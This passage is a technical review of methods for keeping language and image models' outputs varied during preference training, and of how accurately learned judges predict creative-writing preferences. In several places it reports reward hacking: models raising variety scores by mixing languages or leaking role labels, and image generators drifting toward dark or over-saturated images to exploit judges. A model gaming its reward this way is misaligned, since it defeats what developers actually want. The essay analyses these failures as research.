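Slocum and colleagues replace the KL penalty's single coefficient with two, so that a developer can set variety and closeness to the reference model separately. Their method, soft preference learning, maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] + α · H(π) + β · E[ ln π_ref(y | x) ]

where α sets the reward for entropy and β the pull toward the reference model. The best policy is then

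π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · e^( r(y)/α )

Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary KL penalty. Suppose that 60% of readers prefer the ghost story to the comedy, and that the reference model writes the ghost story 95% of the time. If the judge matches the readers' split exactly, the best policies are:

| Setting | Chance of the ghost story |
|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty, β = 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Ordinary penalty, β = 1 | 97% |
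| Separate settings, α = 1 and β = 0.1 | 67% |

Strengthening the ordinary penalty barely helps, while separate settings bring the policy close to the readers' 60–40 split.

The ratio α/β acts like a temperature for whole stories instead of single tokens, making unlikely stories more common without adding the same randomness to every word. Slocum and colleagues compared the method with DPO on chatbot prompts, using nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. The method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairings, and on six it beat every sampling method they tried. The best results came with α below 1. Quality fell as the policy approached the readers' actual split, perhaps because that split includes annotators' mistakes.

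Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, drop the reference model altogether. They look for the policy with the most entropy among those whose average reward reaches a floor R. The solution is

π*(y) = e^( λ · r(y) ) / Z

where λ depends on how high the floor is. Two stories with equal rewards become equally likely, even if the original model wrote one of them 95% of the time.

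Without a reference model, however, only the judge separates stories from meaningless text, and there are far more possible meaningless texts than stories. If ten good stories each received a reward of 1 and a million meaningless texts each received 0, λ would have to reach 11.5 for the stories to get half the probability.

Pan and colleagues trained four models on preference data and tested them on general chatbot questions. Each cell gives the average diversity score, then GPT-4o's quality score out of 10.

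| Model | Before training | Ordinary KL penalty | Soft preference learning | Quality floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.3 / 6.00 | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.7 / 6.29 | 42.9 / 6.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.3 / 5.32 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 43.8 / 5.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 / 7.78 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 / 7.67 | 38.0 / 7.80 | 37.2 / 6.71 | 39.2 / 7.84 |

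The quality-floor method produced more variety than the ordinary penalty on every model. Its quality lead on the two larger models is too small to distinguish from variation between runs.

Soft preference learning did badly on the largest Llama model, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the method treating the two parts of the penalty separately. I doubt this, because they also tested a version of their own method that limits the KL divergence, and its loss for a pair of outputs is the same as soft preference learning's with the coefficients renamed. That version scored 39.7 for diversity and 7.31 for quality on the same model, so the coefficient values are a more likely cause of the poor result.

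The experiments also didn't enforce a floor. The researchers set 1/λ to 0.004 by hand. At that value, the formula would raise readers' preferences to the 250th power, which is even more extreme than the ordinary penalty. The variety they measured presumably reflects a policy that was still far from the formula's optimum when training stopped.

In a separate experiment on mathematics, rewarding entropy on every answer sometimes made the reward fall sharply, because the model could also get the entropy bonus for wrong answers. Applying the entropy term only to correct answers fixed this. A developer training on stories would instead need to apply it only to stories whose judge score is above a cutoff.

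### Dividing the reward by the answer's probability

Sinha and colleagues cancel the head start that ordinary training gives to common answers by dividing each answer's reward by the probability that the policy gives that answer. On average, the number θ_i that controls how often the policy gives answer i then changes in proportion to

r_i − p_i · Σ r_j

Suppose the policy writes the ghost story 90% of the time and the comedy 10%, and each earns a reward of 1. Dividing each reward by the answer's probability gives 1.11 for the ghost story and 10 for the comedy. The ghost story's θ changes by 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and the comedy's by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = +0.8, so the comedy becomes more common until the split is even. If the rewards were 3 and 1, the changes would reach zero at 75% and 25%. The policy converges to giving each answer in proportion to its reward.

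The method runs GRPO and estimates each answer's probability from its share of the group. Sinha and colleagues tested it on three kinds of puzzle, each with a known, finite set of valid answers. Language models trained this way found 43.9%, 90.0% and 60.7% of the valid answers, compared with 16.0%, 31.6% and 9.5% for ordinary GRPO. This is strong evidence that the method works on tasks where a program can tell when two answers are the same.

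Stories don't meet that condition. If all 16 stories in a group are worded differently, each makes up a sixteenth of the group, so the method multiplies every reward by 16 and leaves their proportions unchanged. For the method to be useful, someone would have to decide which stories count as the same answer, perhaps by grouping them by plot. Even then, the model could keep repeating one ghost story and one comedy.

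Proportional sampling also needs a reward with a meaningful zero. Adding 2 to each of two rewards, 3 and 1, changes the split from 75–25 to 62.5–37.5. Training a judge on within-prompt comparisons leaves this added constant undetermined, so the judge's scores don't determine the right proportions.

### Assigning numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a single model to answer the same prompt differently depending on a role number. The training program sends six copies of each prompt, with instructions that run from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", and rewards each answer by

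quality + gate × distance to the nearest other answer − penalties

with adjustable weights on quality and distance. The gate is 1 if the answer's score passes a cutoff and 0 otherwise. To set the cutoff, the program scores five answers from the original model, then adds a fraction of the gap between their highest and average scores to their lowest score.

Scoring each answer by its distance from the nearest other answer gives near-duplicates almost no credit. If five roles produced almost the same lighthouse story and the sixth produced a comedy, an average distance would still give each lighthouse story some credit for differing from the comedy. After training, a user can leave out the role number to get one ordinary answer, or use all six role numbers to get a varied set.

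One of the tests was NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts that the study uses to represent creative writing:

| Model | Distance between answers, before and after | Quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.224 → 0.470 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on | 0.258 → 0.800 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.312 → 0.392 | 4.80 → 6.17 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.408 → 0.521 | 4.14 → 2.70 |

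Variety rose in all four cases, but quality fell in two. The study also reports that variety and quality rose together on Infinite-Chat, another set of open-ended prompts. It measured quality there by accuracy on separate tests, such as arithmetic and general knowledge, run without role numbers. Those scores show that training didn't damage the models' general ability, but they don't measure whether the varied answers were good.

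The gate seems important. Rewarding only variety made the model's accuracy on those tests collapse when it answered in its numbered roles. Summing quality and distance without a gate barely changed variety at a low weight and lowered accuracy at higher weights.

### What should count as different?

Entropy counts any change of wording as a new output, so it can be higher for a policy that only swaps synonyms than for one that varies the plot. Suppose a policy always writes the same lighthouse story but chooses evenly between two synonyms in 20 places. It can produce about a million texts, and its entropy is 20 × ln 2 ≈ 13.9. A policy that chooses evenly among a thousand plots, each with fixed wording, has an entropy of only ln 1000 ≈ 6.9.

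For some image generators, the usual entropy measure can't detect collapse at all. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, studied flow-matching models, which turn random noise into an image over many steps. During reinforcement learning, the model predicts an average next image at each step, and the program adds noise of a preset strength σ. The entropy of one step is

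(d/2) · ln( 2πe · σ² · Δt )

where d is the number of values that describe the image and Δt is the size of the step. Training changes the predicted average but none of the quantities in this formula. The entropy therefore stays the same even if every portrait ends up with a similar face, and in the experiments it stayed flat while the visible variety fell.

The researchers propose measuring "perceptual entropy" instead. At each step, they decode the noisy image and the predicted average, pass both through a network that represents visual content, and measure how far apart the results are. One of their two remedies adds this measure to the reward. The other ties variation in visual content to variation in the generator's compressed representation of images, a quantity that stays almost constant during training. They report a better balance of quality and variety on two image generators.

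The measure still depends on the network that supplies the visual features. When the reward comes from a neural network, the researchers save computation by taking the features from PickScore, a model of people's image preferences. Differences that PickScore's features don't capture may then have little effect on the measure, even if a person would notice them.

Studies of text also disagree about which kind of variety is lost. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the loss in the Olmo 3 models as "semantic, not lexical", meaning that the ideas converge more than the words. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports that preference training reduces variety in sentence structure but preserves variety in meaning. Both findings may be correct, because the second study counts only variety among good outputs, so a model can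 raise its score by producing good outputs more often.

Fiction also varies in ways that measures based on words or embeddings don't capture well. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined stories' emotional arcs and types of opening, and found that variety in both still collapsed in a model trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) argues that changes of theme and emotional swings are part of the task in creative writing. A measure based on plot, arc and opening would probably be closer to what readers notice, but each would need a reliable judge.

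### How much variety is enough?

More variety isn't always better, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* offers a way to tell when there is too much. It compares the chance that two outputs match with the same chance for a target, such as a collection of human answers. If answer i has probability p_i, the chance of a match is Σ p_i², and the ratio is

R = chance of a match for the model / chance of a match for the target

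If people write four kinds of story equally often, the chance that two of their stories are the same kind is 0.25. If a model writes one kind 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time, its chance is 0.52, so R is about 2.1. A model that spreads its stories evenly over ten kinds has an R of 0.4, which the study calls over-dispersion.

Three of the four models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on survey questions, while starting ratios on programming problems ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratio toward 1 from above and below, without any reward for variety. The study also proves that the gap between the two chances is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, so if a model learns the target well, its variety can't be far off.

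The study didn't test this on stories, and human stories may be a poor target for quality. In Chung and colleagues' experiments, the models that only imitated Reddit stories wrote more varied stories than the commercial models but had the lowest quality scores. Imitation may work better as a first stage. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) continues a model's pretraining on varied creative writing before reinforcement learning, so the later stage can draw on more kinds of story.

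### Gaming the variety score

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can exploit a measure of variety just as it exploits a judge of quality. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, models sometimes raised their variety score by mixing languages. The quality gate alone did not prevent this, and quality fell without a penalty for language mixing. The method also penalises excessive length and leaked role labels, but penalties cover only the tricks that researchers have thought of.

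A quality gate is even less useful against superficial rewording, because a well-written paraphrase of a good story is still good. Swapping synonyms should affect embedding-based measures of variety less than those based on word counts. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) targets variety in meaning partly because earlier methods focused on differences in wording. But two stories with very different embeddings can still have the same emotional arc.

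Developers can at least avoid testing a model with the same measure they used to train it. Chung and colleagues used the same two embedding models for the training weights and the automatic tests, so their human comparison is stronger evidence than those scores. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, the distance between Qwen3-8B's answers on Infinite-Chat rose by 265%, while the score from a separately trained classifier rose by 18%. The scales differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the first figure alone would probably exaggerate the improvement.

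The objection is a reason to check these methods carefully, but not to abandon them. When the researchers asked the original Qwen3-8B for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, it named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model's six roles named six different books, a clear improvement, although four had similar titles (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*).

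## How well learned judges predict creative preferences

A quality gate or floor is only as good as its judge. If the judge can't tell a good ghost story from a dull one, training can preserve plenty of variety among dull stories. Researchers usually test a judge on pairs of outputs that people have already compared and count how often it picks the one people preferred, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

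Judges differ in what they produce. A score-based judge gives each story a number separately and picks the one with the higher number. A verdict-writing judge reads both stories together and answers "A" or "B". A reasoning judge does the same but writes an explanation first. Developers can train any of these on creative comparisons, or ask a general-purpose chatbot for a verdict without that training.

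### Stories that won votes on Reddit

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built the *LitBench* test from stories and votes on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. Raw vote counts would mislead because older stories have had longer to collect votes. The researchers kept stories with at least 10 upvotes and used a pair only if the two stories' upvotes differed by at least 25% and the story with more upvotes was posted later. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so they dropped pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 newer test pairs.

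| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Score-based, trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Verdict-writing, trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Reasoning, trained on LitBench | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |

Careful filtering helped more than extra data. A small judge trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65%. Another, trained on about a million pairs without the length balancing, reached 70% and mostly preferred the longer story.

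The 78% measures agreement with Reddit's readers, which isn't quite the same as literary quality. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes also reflect humor, posting time and the author's reputation. They read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had a surprise twist or a good joke.

The judge did much worse on other kinds of writing. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked crowd-workers to choose between the stories the judge ranked best and worst. People chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. The best and worst of 64 stories should be among the easiest pairs to separate, yet the researchers treat this result as validation. On five other sets of comparisons, mostly of edited or AI-written text, the judge scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the rest.

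### Pairs without obvious mistakes

WritingPreferenceBench, first released in October 2025, deliberately leaves out easy cases. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models write in 51 categories, from poems to product reviews. They screened out responses with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators rated the rest from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (creative and fit to publish). A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response and the scores differed by at least a point. The benchmark has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs, which the paper describes as matched for correctness and length.

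Four score-based judges averaged 52.7% on it, and 14 untrained language models averaged 53.9%. Reward models that reason first scored 81.8%, and the paper suggests that predicting taste may require explicit reasoning.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The 81.8% comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs, and the same model scored 73.3% on the Chinese ones. The other two reasoning reward models scored between 50% and 63%, and the average across all three models and both languages is about 65%. Among the chatbots not trained as judges, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English at its high reasoning setting, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, a non-reasoning model, scored 68.7%.

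The low average for score-based judges is also questionable. One of the four, AceMath, was designed for mathematics. Its English results are identical to another judge's in seven of the eight genres, so one of the two rows probably contains a copying error.

Much of the variation in a judge's accuracy between genres, which Ying and colleagues emphasize, could be chance. The lowest and highest accuracies for score-based judges, 18.2% and 81.8%, both come from Chinese poetry and correspond to 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11. Nearly all the other Chinese poetry results also fit a sample of 11 pairs. On a sample that small, a judge that guessed would typically score about 15 percentage points above or below 50%.

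Later models have not done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested untrained judges on 526 of the pairs. Their accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%, with GPT-5.2 at 52.7%. Giving the judges a rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 4.6 points but did not raise any other judge's. Stronger models released since then may do better.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

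Part of the gap between 78% and 53% comes from training. The best LitBench judges were trained on thousands of pairs from the same forum as the test, while the judges on WritingPreferenceBench had no training on its annotators' ratings. The gap is smaller among untrained judges, with ten averaging about 67% on LitBench and 14 averaging 53.9% on WritingPreferenceBench, though the two groups contain mostly different models.

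The labels also record different things. A Reddit score combines many readers' reactions to human-written stories, while the WritingPreferenceBench labels come from three trained people who rated AI-written text for creativity, style and emotional effect.

Another explanation, from Ying and colleagues, is that judges mainly learn to spot errors and struggle when there are none. This may be true of general-purpose reward models. But Fein and colleagues found that bad grammar and incoherence weren't typical of LitBench's losing stories either, so error-spotting probably can't explain most of the 78%. Training a judge on ratings like those in WritingPreferenceBench, then testing it on new pairs, would show whether such preferences are hard to learn or were just missing from the judges' training data.

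The benchmarks also seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps, since it lowered accuracy on LitBench. The training method may matter, because Fein and colleagues taught their judge to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that this kind of imitation improved a judge's accuracy less than reinforcement learning did. In that study, trained reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed sets of creative writing but less effective when they supplied the training signal for another model. A judge's written explanation is also an unreliable guide to the reasons for its choice. *What is Good?* (2026), a study of how models rate literary texts, found that the models' stated reasons did not always match their scores.

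### Picking the best of four

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 1,133 story prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones. Random guessing would pick the preferred story 25% of the time. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, picked it 66.3% of the time, and several published reward models did worse than guessing. The researchers then trained their own judge on about 100,000 pairs of stories, which raised its accuracy from 53.5% to 75.0%.

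These figures aren't on the same scale as LitBench's, though they look similar, because a judge is correct here only if it ranks the preferred story above all three others. If GPT-4o does that 66.3% of the time, its accuracy on single pairs is between 66% and 89%, depending on how many of the three it still ranks below the preferred story when it gets the question wrong.

Language models also helped produce the labels. Four models ranked the AI-written stories, and people then checked the result or, where the models strongly disagreed, ranked the stories themselves. An untrained judge may therefore score well partly because its rankings resemble those of other language models.

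Existing judges did noticeably worse on prompts where the preferred story was written by a person and the rejected ones by AI. The new judge did better on these prompts, but about 30,000 of its training pairs consisted of a human story and an AI rewrite of it, with the human version always labelled as better, so it could have learned to recognise human writing instead of good writing.

Another experiment avoids this problem because one model, Llama-3.1-70B, wrote all the stories. People ranked 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and each judge picked one story per prompt. In head-to-head comparisons with other judges, the new judge picked the worse story less than 30% of the time. This is the study's best evidence that its judge learned something about quality.

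### Order and length

A judge that compares two stories side by side may favor one position regardless of the stories' content. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted how often a judge chose the same position both times, which meant picking a different story each time. Kimi-K2.6 did this on 10.6% of the creative writing pairs, GPT-5.2 on 46.0%, and GPT-4o-mini on 78.7%.

The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results. Each contradiction then counts as half right, so if q is the share of contradictory pairs and c is the accuracy on the rest,

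accuracy = q/2 + (1 − q) · c

DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on 62.0% of pairs and had an overall accuracy of 58.4%. If it never declared a tie, about 72% of its consistent answers must have been correct. The same calculation gives only 57% for Kimi-K2.6, so position bias can't explain Kimi's poor result. Position bias does hide some of DeepSeek's ability, although DeepSeek's consistent answers may be on the easier pairs.

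Image judges have the same problem. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), panels of five professional designers compared AI-generated posters, logos and other graphic designs. Six untrained vision-language models gave contradictory verdicts on 44% to 87% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the images. Larger versions of one model, Qwen3-VL, did so less often but were hardly more accurate.

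Score-based judges avoid position bias because they read one story at a time, but they can still learn to reward length. Before balancing, a rule that always chose the longer story would have agreed with Reddit's readers 65% of the time. WritingPreferenceBench claims to match pairs for length, but length may help there too. Its preferred English texts average 1,450 words and its rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 960 and 790, so some very long preferred texts account for much of the difference in averages.

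A preference for longer stories isn't always a mistake, since a longer story may have a fuller plot. Balancing the pairs by length tests more narrowly whether a judge can find the better story when length isn't a clue. This test is more useful for training, because adding words is one of the easiest things for a model to learn.

### What is the highest possible score?

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) compared seven reward models. They scored 59.0% to 84.1% on a benchmark that mostly measures correctness, but only 60.0% to 68.7% on subjective everyday requests. The paper links this apparent ceiling to the finding that people agree with one another only about 70% to 80% of the time.

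People's disagreement does limit a judge's accuracy, but the limit depends on how many people stand behind each label. Suppose 60% of all readers prefer the ghost story to the comedy, and a judge knows this and always picks the ghost story. If researchers label the pair by asking randomly chosen readers, the judge will match the label this often:

| Readers behind the label | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
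| 1 | 60% |
| Majority of 3 | 65% |
| Majority of 5 | 68% |
| Majority of 101 | 98% |

The judge is the same in every row. The number of people behind each label may be another reason why scores are higher on LitBench, where each story had at least 10 upvotes, than on WritingPreferenceBench, where three people rated each response. Even with a score of 98%, the judge would pick the wrong story for 40% of readers.

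The designers' choices in *TASTE* show how easily a ceiling can be miscalculated. The five designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. On average, the share of designers who agreed with the majority was

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 74.1%

Zhu and colleagues use this as the accuracy of a single designer, and as one of two ceilings for a model. But it counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority that the designer is trying to match. Suppose we instead compare each designer with the other four and count a tie as half right. In a 3–2 split, a designer on the winning side now faces a 2–2 tie, and one on the losing side is outvoted 3–1, so the average score for such a pair is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The total becomes

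0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 60.2%

The best of nine existing systems agreed with the majority 54.3% of the time. A small judge that the researchers trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%. This is well below the 74.1% figure, but about as well as one designer predicts the others. The comparison isn't exact, because the judge was compared with all five designers and each designer with only the other four.

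### How much of taste can anyone write down?

Spangher and colleagues, who split preference into checkable, describable and unexplained parts, tried to measure how much of it written criteria can capture. They built their dataset, CreativePreferences, from decisions people had already made rather than new judgments from raters. Its 42 prediction tasks cover community votes, decisions by gatekeepers such as publishers, and expert selections such as awards and best-of lists.

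For each task, several algorithms searched the texts for features that predict success. The researchers turned each feature into both a program and a written criterion for a language model to apply. For stories, one program analyzes paragraphing and how action builds, and one criterion is whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages. The researchers then trained models on the programs' results alone, on the results from the programs and criteria together, and on the full text.

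They measured each model by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of predictable preference that the programs and criteria capture together is

( AUC with criteria − 0.5 ) / ( AUC with full text − 0.5 )

For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, the 144 criteria captured (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 57%, of predictable preference. Programs alone captured less, as little as 13% on some tasks. Going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that adding more would never raise it above 0.668.

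The 57% may be too low, because a model that reads the full text can use clues unrelated to quality. When the researchers removed such clues, the full-text model's AUC fell by about 0.05, and they estimate it would eventually settle at 0.73. Measured against 0.73, the criteria capture about 72%. A substantial gap remains, but its size depends on which clues count as irrelevant.

The gap also depends on who is choosing. For best-of lists compiled by experts, the criteria predicted the selections as well as the full text did. Experts may apply standards that are easier to state than a crowd's tastes.

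For example, the two kinds of model chose very different stories from 22 written for a prompt about a necromancer. The model using criteria chose a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with plenty of escalation and payoff. The full-text model chose a first-person account with a distinctive voice and no dialogue. Each ranked the other's choice around tenth. Nobody recorded which of these stories readers preferred, but when the two models disagreed on real Reddit stories, the full-text model picked the readers' favorite about 1.5 times as often as the criteria model did.

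### High marks for nonsense

All these tests use text that someone meant to be readable, but Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, also tested text that wasn't. He started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera, according to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star from March 2026. He then made increasingly strange versions by adding film-noir atmosphere, technical jargon and references to the body, and asked GPT models to rate each one out of 10 for literary quality. The most extreme version was close to meaningless, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

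Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated nonsense above the plain text, even with their reasoning features on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower a model's assessment of it.

Heilig argues that giving AI agents human-like aesthetic judgment will make them seem irrational to people. He also warns that the effect could pass from one model to the next, because developers increasingly use models to judge each other's work. He says his tests showed this happening. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, agreed that such blind spots could be exploited but doubted that people are so different from models.

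The ratings alone can't settle that disagreement. Three flat sentences about a man in the rain have little literary quality, and some human readers might also give higher marks to something that sounds like experimental poetry. Asking people to rate the same passages would show whether the models' preferences are unusual.

Other evidence suggests that models respond to more than fancy vocabulary. In *What is Good?*, simplifying a text's vocabulary lowered its rating by only 0.41 points on average, compared with 2.8 points for damaging its structure and 2.3 for damaging its voice. The two results are compatible, since ornate words might matter little in a good text but a lot in one with nothing else to judge.

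The wording of the question can also make a judge less reliable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. When asked which of two stories was more creative, every assistant-trained judge failed a basic competence check that both original models passed. A developer who wants to reward creativity may therefore get worse judgments by naming creativity in the question.

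## Training on comparisons between outputs for the same prompt

Group-based training can magnify tiny differences between scores, because it divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 3.01, 3.00, 3.00 and 2.99 give the same advantages as 5, 3, 3 and 1 (+1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41), although a gap of a hundredth of a point is probably noise.

Several recent methods try to fix this by having the judge compare the outputs in a group and basing the reward on wins and losses. They differ mainly in how many comparisons they make and how they treat ties.

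### The illusory advantage

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem the "illusory advantage" and attributes it to dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the group's scores. The paper describes the update as growing in proportion to 1/σ, which is slightly misleading because the gaps between scores shrink along with σ, and the average squared advantage is always 1. The problem is that the advantages don't shrink when the judge scores the outputs almost equally.

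Random errors would partly cancel out over thousands of prompts, but a consistent bias would not. Suppose a judge gives dark images an extra 0.01 points. This hardly matters among four images of very different quality. If the four are equally good, though, the darkest gets the highest advantage every time, and the policy learns to make dark images.

Something similar happened when the researchers trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with two pointwise judges, UnifiedReward and HPSv2. With UnifiedReward, scores rose while the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores also kept rising, but the images became badly over-saturated from about step 160. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered and its images deteriorated sooner, as the explanation predicts. But two judges are too few to establish the cause, and HPSv2 may simply have been easier to exploit.

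### Rewarding the share of comparisons won

Pref-GRPO keeps the group and the update rule but changes the reward. A judge compares every pair of images in a group of G, and each image's reward is the share of the others that it beats:

w_i = ( number of outputs that output i beats ) / ( G − 1 )

These win rates replace the scores in the advantage formula. Suppose a judge ranks the ghost story first, then the comedy, the last day at work and the fable, and every comparison agrees with that ranking. The win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.37, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

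Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images for each. They tested it on UniGenBench, their own benchmark, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether images match the details of 600 prompts. They also used three automatic measures of image quality that were not used in training, including the two shown here.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
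|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

The pairwise judge gave the best result on every measure. Its lead over UnifiedReward's scores was largest for rendering written text (47.1 against 34.4) and for logical relations such as cause and contrast (44.1 against 32.1).

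Most of the improvement seems to come from the new judge, though, and not from counting wins. Converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates, while keeping the same judge, added only 0.70 points on UniGenBench. Switching to the pairwise judge, a reasoning model called UnifiedReward-Think, added another 5.14.

The researchers report that the conversion alone also greatly reduced the drift toward dark images, which is better support for their argument. But their evidence is a set of sample images. The quality measures can't confirm the reduction, because even the over-saturated HPSv2 model scored higher than the original model on all three.

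### Why counting wins can still amplify noise

Win rates are also divided by the standard deviation. If a judge's choices follow the scores 3.01, 3.00, 3.00 and 2.99, and the judge picks a winner between the two tied outputs, the win rates are again 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Scores of 5, 3, 3 and 1 would give the same win rates. Counting wins therefore stretches a gap of 0.02 points over the whole range from 0 to 1, even before the division.

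Wang and colleagues list this wider spread in the rewards as a benefit of their method, but it doesn't mean that the judge has detected larger differences in quality. The bias toward dark images can also remain. If darkness decides the comparisons between four equally good images, the darkest one wins every comparison it is in.

Win rates limit the effect of outliers. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above seven equal ones has an advantage of 2.65, while the top image in a complete ranking has an advantage of 1.53. This may explain part of the reduction in dark images, if the images that best exploited UnifiedReward also had unusually high scores.

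Random verdicts are harder to deal with. If a judge picks the winner of every pair at random in a group of eight, the win rates typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a consistent ranking. Dividing by the standard deviation scales both to the same size, so random verdicts change the policy as much as real preferences do. Skipping the division, as Dr. GRPO does, would make the updates from random verdicts about 40% smaller than those from a consistent ranking but wouldn't remove them.

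The researchers tested a milder kind of noise by randomly reversing 10% of the verdicts during training. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. This is encouraging, but a real judge tends to err in favor of the same features each time, so its mistakes would accumulate more than random reversals.

### The cost of comparing every pair

A group of G outputs has G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so 8 outputs need 28 comparisons and 16 need 120, while pointwise scoring needs one judgment per output. In Wang and colleagues' tests, switching from scores to comparisons raised the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step for groups of 8, and from 5 to 22 seconds for groups of 16. The time grew more slowly than the number of comparisons because the judge handled many requests at once. The request counts in these tests imply that the judge compared each pair only once, so there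 was no check on whether it favored images in a particular position.

Tournaments can reduce the number of comparisons. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to write long research reports, with eight reports per prompt. In the simplest version, the judge compares the reports in pairs, the winners advance, and each win earns a point. One tournament among eight reports takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 comparisons. The program reshuffles the reports and repeats the tournament several times, then rescales the eight reports' total points to run from 0 to 1.

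| Reward used in training | Score after one pass through the data | Score after two |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per report, GRPO | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| One overall score per report, Dr. GRPO | 35.95 | 37.38 |
| Scores on a rubric, GRPO | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Scores on a rubric, GDPO (another GRPO variant) | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 52.28 | 47.81 |
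| Four knockout tournaments | 46.33 | 55.04 |

The untrained model scored 32.13, so training on a single overall score first improved the model and then erased the whole gain. Skipping the division by the standard deviation prevented that decline but produced little improvement. The best tournaments beat every other method. It is less clear whether comparing outputs works better than pointwise scoring, because GDPO, which uses rubric scores, did as well as all-pairs comparison after two passes.

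Results for knockout tournaments also vary in ways that look like chance. Three tournaments beat four by 6 points after one pass and lost by 7 after two. Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament settings, and picking the best of ten exaggerates the benefit. The same Qwen model served as the training judge and the final evaluator, so part of the gain may reflect that model's preferences. Four tournaments also take 28 comparisons, as many as comparing every pair.

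*MatrixReward* (2026) varied the type of judgment more carefully. It computes rewards from a table of judgments on each criterion in a rubric. Filling the table with comparisons gave an average of 63.02 on four benchmarks, while filling it with independent scores gave 57.86. The best ordinary pointwise method reached 56.09, so most of *MatrixReward*'s improvement over that method came from using comparisons.

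### One random opponent for the whole group

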